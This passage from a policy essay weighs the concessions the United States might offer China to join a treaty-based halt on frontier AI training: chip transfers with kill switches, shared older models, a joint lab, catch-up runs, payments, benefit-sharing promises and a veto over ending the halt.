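| The United States hands over 450,000 | 550,000 | 550,000 | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
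| The United States scraps 900,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |

If China bought another 400,000 chips, the American lead would fall from tenfold to twofold. But the time China would need for a breakout would also fall, from more than three years to less than eight months, leaving other countries much less time to stop it.

The United States could still break out fastest, however many chips China bought. The added danger is that a second country could break out too. But equal stocks of chips would make a breakout less tempting, because the rival could begin its own run as soon as it noticed, leaving the first country only a short head start. The rival's response could, however, turn one violation into a race.

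Moving or scrapping chips would narrow the gap and slow the fastest breakout. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying chips would lengthen breakout times, but they would rather track the chips because they could be so useful for running existing models. The burden of scrapping would also fall almost entirely on the United States, which is unlikely to agree to it. Limiting chip production and giving China a larger share of the new chips would have a similar effect more slowly, as old chips wore out.

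### What monitoring would change

Washington would find extra chips for China easier to accept if they sat in monitored data centres, as the draft requires for all large clusters. Inspectors would notice quickly if China expelled them and started a huge training run, but noticing wouldn't stop it. The slow cabling described earlier would delay the run somewhat, because engineers would have to replace it first.

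Stopping a breakout without an attack would require a way to disable the chips. MIRI's draft treaty allows for remote deactivation and gives control of it to its governing body, the Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Either country could therefore veto an order to disable its own chips.

The mutual kill switches that Scher and colleagues mention as an optional addition would avoid this problem, because each country could shut down the other's chips without anyone's permission. They would also protect China from having the offer withdrawn. If the United States disabled 500,000 Chinese chips to preserve its lead, China could disable a million American ones.

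Nobody can build switches this reliable yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could resist covert tampering by a capable state. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues think fitting the controls to existing chips could take another year or two.

Until then, Chinese companies could rent chips in American data centres. This would narrow the gap in inference without adding to China's breakout capacity, but the United States could end the arrangement at any time. China has good reason to worry about that, because the United States has repeatedly tightened its chip export controls since introducing them in 2022.

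A third country could host the chips instead, so that neither government could easily seize them. Or the United States could release chips in stages as the locks improved, starting with rented capacity and moving to chips on Chinese soil. The prospect of the next delivery would give China a reason to keep complying, but China would have to trust the United States to keep delivering.

### Copies of older models

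The American lead in models would be easier to give away. Scher and Lisa Thiergart sketch such a deal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In their scenario, an American company builds an AI system that can automate almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. China might also get the previous generation of AI models or a direct economic benefit from American growth.

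Scher and Thiergart discuss the compensation in only one sentence. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, look at model sharing in more detail and note that it would be effectively free. But they doubt that a simple promise to share would work, because a country could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one.

A halt would solve much of this problem, since one transfer could keep the two countries level for as long as the halt lasted. The United States could still hide a model it had trained before the treaty, so Chinese inspectors would want to see records of earlier training runs.

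Once China had a copy of the American model, the United States couldn't take it back, but the effect on a breakout would be fairly small. In the earlier example, where the United States starts at 100 points and China at 95, having an equally good model would cut China's breakout time from four and a half years to four.

Proliferation is a more serious problem. The best American models are very good at hacking, and anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards. Washington would probably prefer to share an older generation, or to keep the shared copy in a monitored data centre. MIRI's draft also requires the owner's consent, so Washington might have to pay OpenAI or Anthropic for a licence.

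### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib make a much more ambitious proposal, to merge a leading American AI company and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one laboratory. Both governments would put their AI investment into it to keep it ahead of everyone else. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. Since a good model is of little use without chips to run it, the two countries would also divide their inference compute roughly equally.

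That last condition would be a large concession by the United States. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has ten, then for an equal split the United States would have to hand over 4.5 units or wait for China to acquire nine more.

Goldstein and Salib propose the laboratory as an alternative to a halt, not as an incentive to join one. They call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". Giving up advanced AI also means giving up the cures and wealth it might have produced, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals. A laboratory that has to stay at the frontier also could not operate under MIRI's training limit.

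A joint laboratory would make more sense at the end of a halt. The treaty could guarantee China an equal place in the single, monitored project that MIRI suggests for that stage. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose starting one multinational laboratory immediately, with a moratorium for everyone else and benefits for all signatories. But some members would not see its internal research, and it's hard to imagine China accepting that while Americans worked inside.

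A safety laboratory could operate during the halt. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint safety project whose commercially valuable inventions would belong to all its members or be available to them cheaply. Such a project would carry much less risk than joint frontier development, but it would do little to improve China's position in models or chips.

### A period for catching up

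The treaty could instead give China a higher training limit for a while, much as the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time to comply. No one seems to have developed this idea into a proposal for AI.

Suppose negotiators let China train one model to match an American model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP two years earlier. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, China would need a ninth as much compute, or about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 56 times MIRI's limit, but 100,000 H100s could finish the run in about six and a half days while inspectors watched. An exception for the full 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be too generous, because better algorithms would let China go well past the American model.

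The draft may already allow a single supervised training run above the limit. It lets the inspectorate authorise training above the limit for activities that its director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China objects, though its examples are things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Giving China a copy of the American model would create the same equality without giving Chinese engineers practice at training larger models. Beijing might still prefer the exception, since its companies would own the resulting model and would not have to trust a rival's software. American companies might prefer the exception too, because they could keep their own weights secret.

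### Money

Draft treaties that promise to share the benefits of AI tend to be vague about how much anyone would get. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, would commit its members to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, but sets no amounts.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* cites Dennis and others, who suggest that sharing AI technology might attract countries behind the frontier and also help leading states win a larger share of the world market. The gain in market share would make the offer less attractive to China. Chinese companies want the same foreign customers, so a programme that spread American AI abroad could widen the gap that concerns Beijing.

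Direct payments to the Chinese government are possible but not promising. China is not short of money, and cash would not narrow the gap in models. American politicians would also find the payments very hard to defend. The United States could quietly pay more than half of the treaty's running costs, since the draft lets the Executive Council decide how much each of its members contributes, but this would be a small concession.

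Payments to the companies that lose from a halt would be more useful. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy AI chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored data centres. Chinese AI companies that expected such payments would have less reason to lobby against the treaty.

### A promise to share the gains

The United States would give up less today by making a promise about the future than by providing chips or models. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest such a promise in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China could agree that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of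 controlling all of them.

Suppose a trailing state can choose between a guaranteed 20% share for joining and a 20% chance of controlling everything. Both options give it 20% on average, but it will prefer the guarantee if it values each additional gain less than the last. For example, if the value of a share is the square root of its percentage, controlling 100% is worth only ten times as much as controlling 1%. The guaranteed 20% is then worth √20, or about 4.5, while the 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √100, or 2. The trailing state would therefore accept any guaranteed share above 4%.

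The leading state can gain as well. An 80% chance of everything is worth 8 to it, the same as a sure 64%. Any deal that gave the trailing state between 4% and 36%, and the leading state the rest, would therefore be better for both than gambling.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if cooperation helped the world reach enormous abundance safely, a smaller share of it could be worth more to a country than what it should expect to get by competing. But this argument works better for wealth than for power, because a government that mainly wanted to dominate its rival would not be satisfied with a smaller share of a richer world.

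The main weakness is that the winner would have no reason to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this, so they want a binding agreement before anyone builds superintelligence. They hope advanced AI will eventually help governments make commitments they can't break. A halt might prevent anyone from developing such AI, and China would have to decide whether to join before it existed.

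The promise should also apply only to countries that join the halt. In the earlier example with a 27% chance of winning, the race was worth 0.08 to the trailing state because the loser of a safe race got nothing. If the loser could count on a fifth of the winner's payoff, the race would be worth 0.20, and refusing the halt would look much more attractive. An unconditional promise could therefore weaken one of China's reasons to stop.

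### A veto over ending the halt

China would depend less on American goodwill if the race could not legally restart without its consent. MIRI's draft treaty requires that consent. The Executive Council can amend the treaty only if Washington and Beijing agree, and either can veto the inspectorate's decisions, including changes to the training limits. Other members can only recommend amendments. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis also count influence as a major incentive to join, because it gives countries otherwise sidelined in a race some control over its direction.

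A veto could be worth a lot to a trailing state that fears the leader's head start. Suppose that, on the earlier scale from 0 (losing everything) to 1 (winning safely), the halt is worth 0.5 to China while it lasts and a renewed race is worth 0.08. If Beijing saw a 40% chance that the United States would restart the race when it suited, joining would be worth about 0.33. If a veto reduced that chance to 10%, joining would be worth about 0.46, even if China received no extra chips or models.

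The United States would probably give up less by offering China a vote on when the halt ends than by supplying hardware. It would keep its companies, chips and models, and China could not use a vote to train anything. If the two governments disagreed about whether superintelligence had become safe, the halt would continue, which is the cautious outcome.

A veto would not narrow the gap in ordinary AI, and the United States could escape it by leaving the treaty. The draft's exit rules would then require it to give up its large chip clusters, but it's unclear who could enforce those rules against the United States. Mutual kill switches would make the veto more credible.

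The draft also gives both countries vetoes that could weaken the halt. The director-general of the inspectorate can tighten the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The limits may have to be lowered regularly, and either government could demand something in return for its approval each time. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the council's approval too, so each country could block an inspection of itself.

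The treaty could require consent from both the United States and China to loosen the rules, but not to tighten them in an emergency or inspect a suspicious site. China would still have the protection it needs most, with fewer chances to obstruct the treaty than if it could veto every decision.

### Comparing the offers

| Offer | Source | Would it narrow the gap? | Could Washington take it back? | Added danger | Would Washington accept? |
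|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to monitored infrastructure | Scher and colleagues | No | Not easily | Little | Yes |
| More chips | Logical possibility | Yes | Yes, if rented or locked | High without locks | Perhaps in stages |
| Copies of older models | Scher and Thiergart | Yes, in models | No | Mostly hacking | Perhaps |
| Joint frontier laboratory | Goldstein and Salib | Yes | Only in part | High | Unlikely |
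| A supervised catch-up run | Logical possibility | Yes, in models | No | Moderate | Perhaps |
| Money for Beijing | Logical possibility | No | Only future payments | Little | Unlikely |
| A promise to share gains | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Only after the race | Yes | Little | Perhaps |
| A veto over ending the halt | Scher and colleagues | No, but it would limit how the leader could use it | By leaving the treaty | Little, if it covers only loosening | More readily than hardware |

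The veto and the older models complement each other, because the models would narrow the gap during the halt and the veto would protect China when the halt ended. Neither would require the United States to ship chips before reliable locks existed, though it could ship more chips later.

### Whether the United States should pay

Many Americans would object to giving China anything. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the American lead in AI is essential to national security and that the country would be foolish to "tie its own hands". They expect authoritarian governments to ignore their commitments and use any limits on American companies to catch up or race ahead. Their objection is to AI treaties in general, but it is stronger when a treaty includes compensation, because the United States would be actively helping China catch up.

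Their argument is strongest against a treaty that nobody can verify. If inspectors and kill switches worked, China could not keep advancing while American companies stopped. Katzke and Futerman also point out that the United States doesn't need to race to superintelligence to preserve a general technological advantage over China. It could share an older model and still have better chip designers and richer technology companies.

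Compensating China does make a halt less valuable to the United States. In the earlier example, the United States has a 73% chance of winning the race, and whoever wins has a 15% chance of losing control. If a halt with its lead intact is worth 0.5 to the United States, it should prefer the halt when a catastrophe is at least 0.8 times as bad as winning is good. If compensation lowered that value to 0.4, the catastrophe would have to be about 1.5 times as bad. An American government that took human extinction seriously would put the figure well above either threshold.

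This calculation would not persuade McBride and Thierer, because they doubt that AI is so dangerous. They cite research suggesting that it is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Someone who sees little danger in racing would consider any concession for a halt too large. A smaller offer to China would not resolve this disagreement, which is about whether to halt at all.

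Washington could also make concessions for something Beijing would have done anyway. Even if Chinese leaders privately feared superintelligence enough to want a halt on equal terms, they would still have reason to ask for chips first. American negotiators could start by offering the veto, giving up little if China needed nothing more, and keep the chips for later in the talks.
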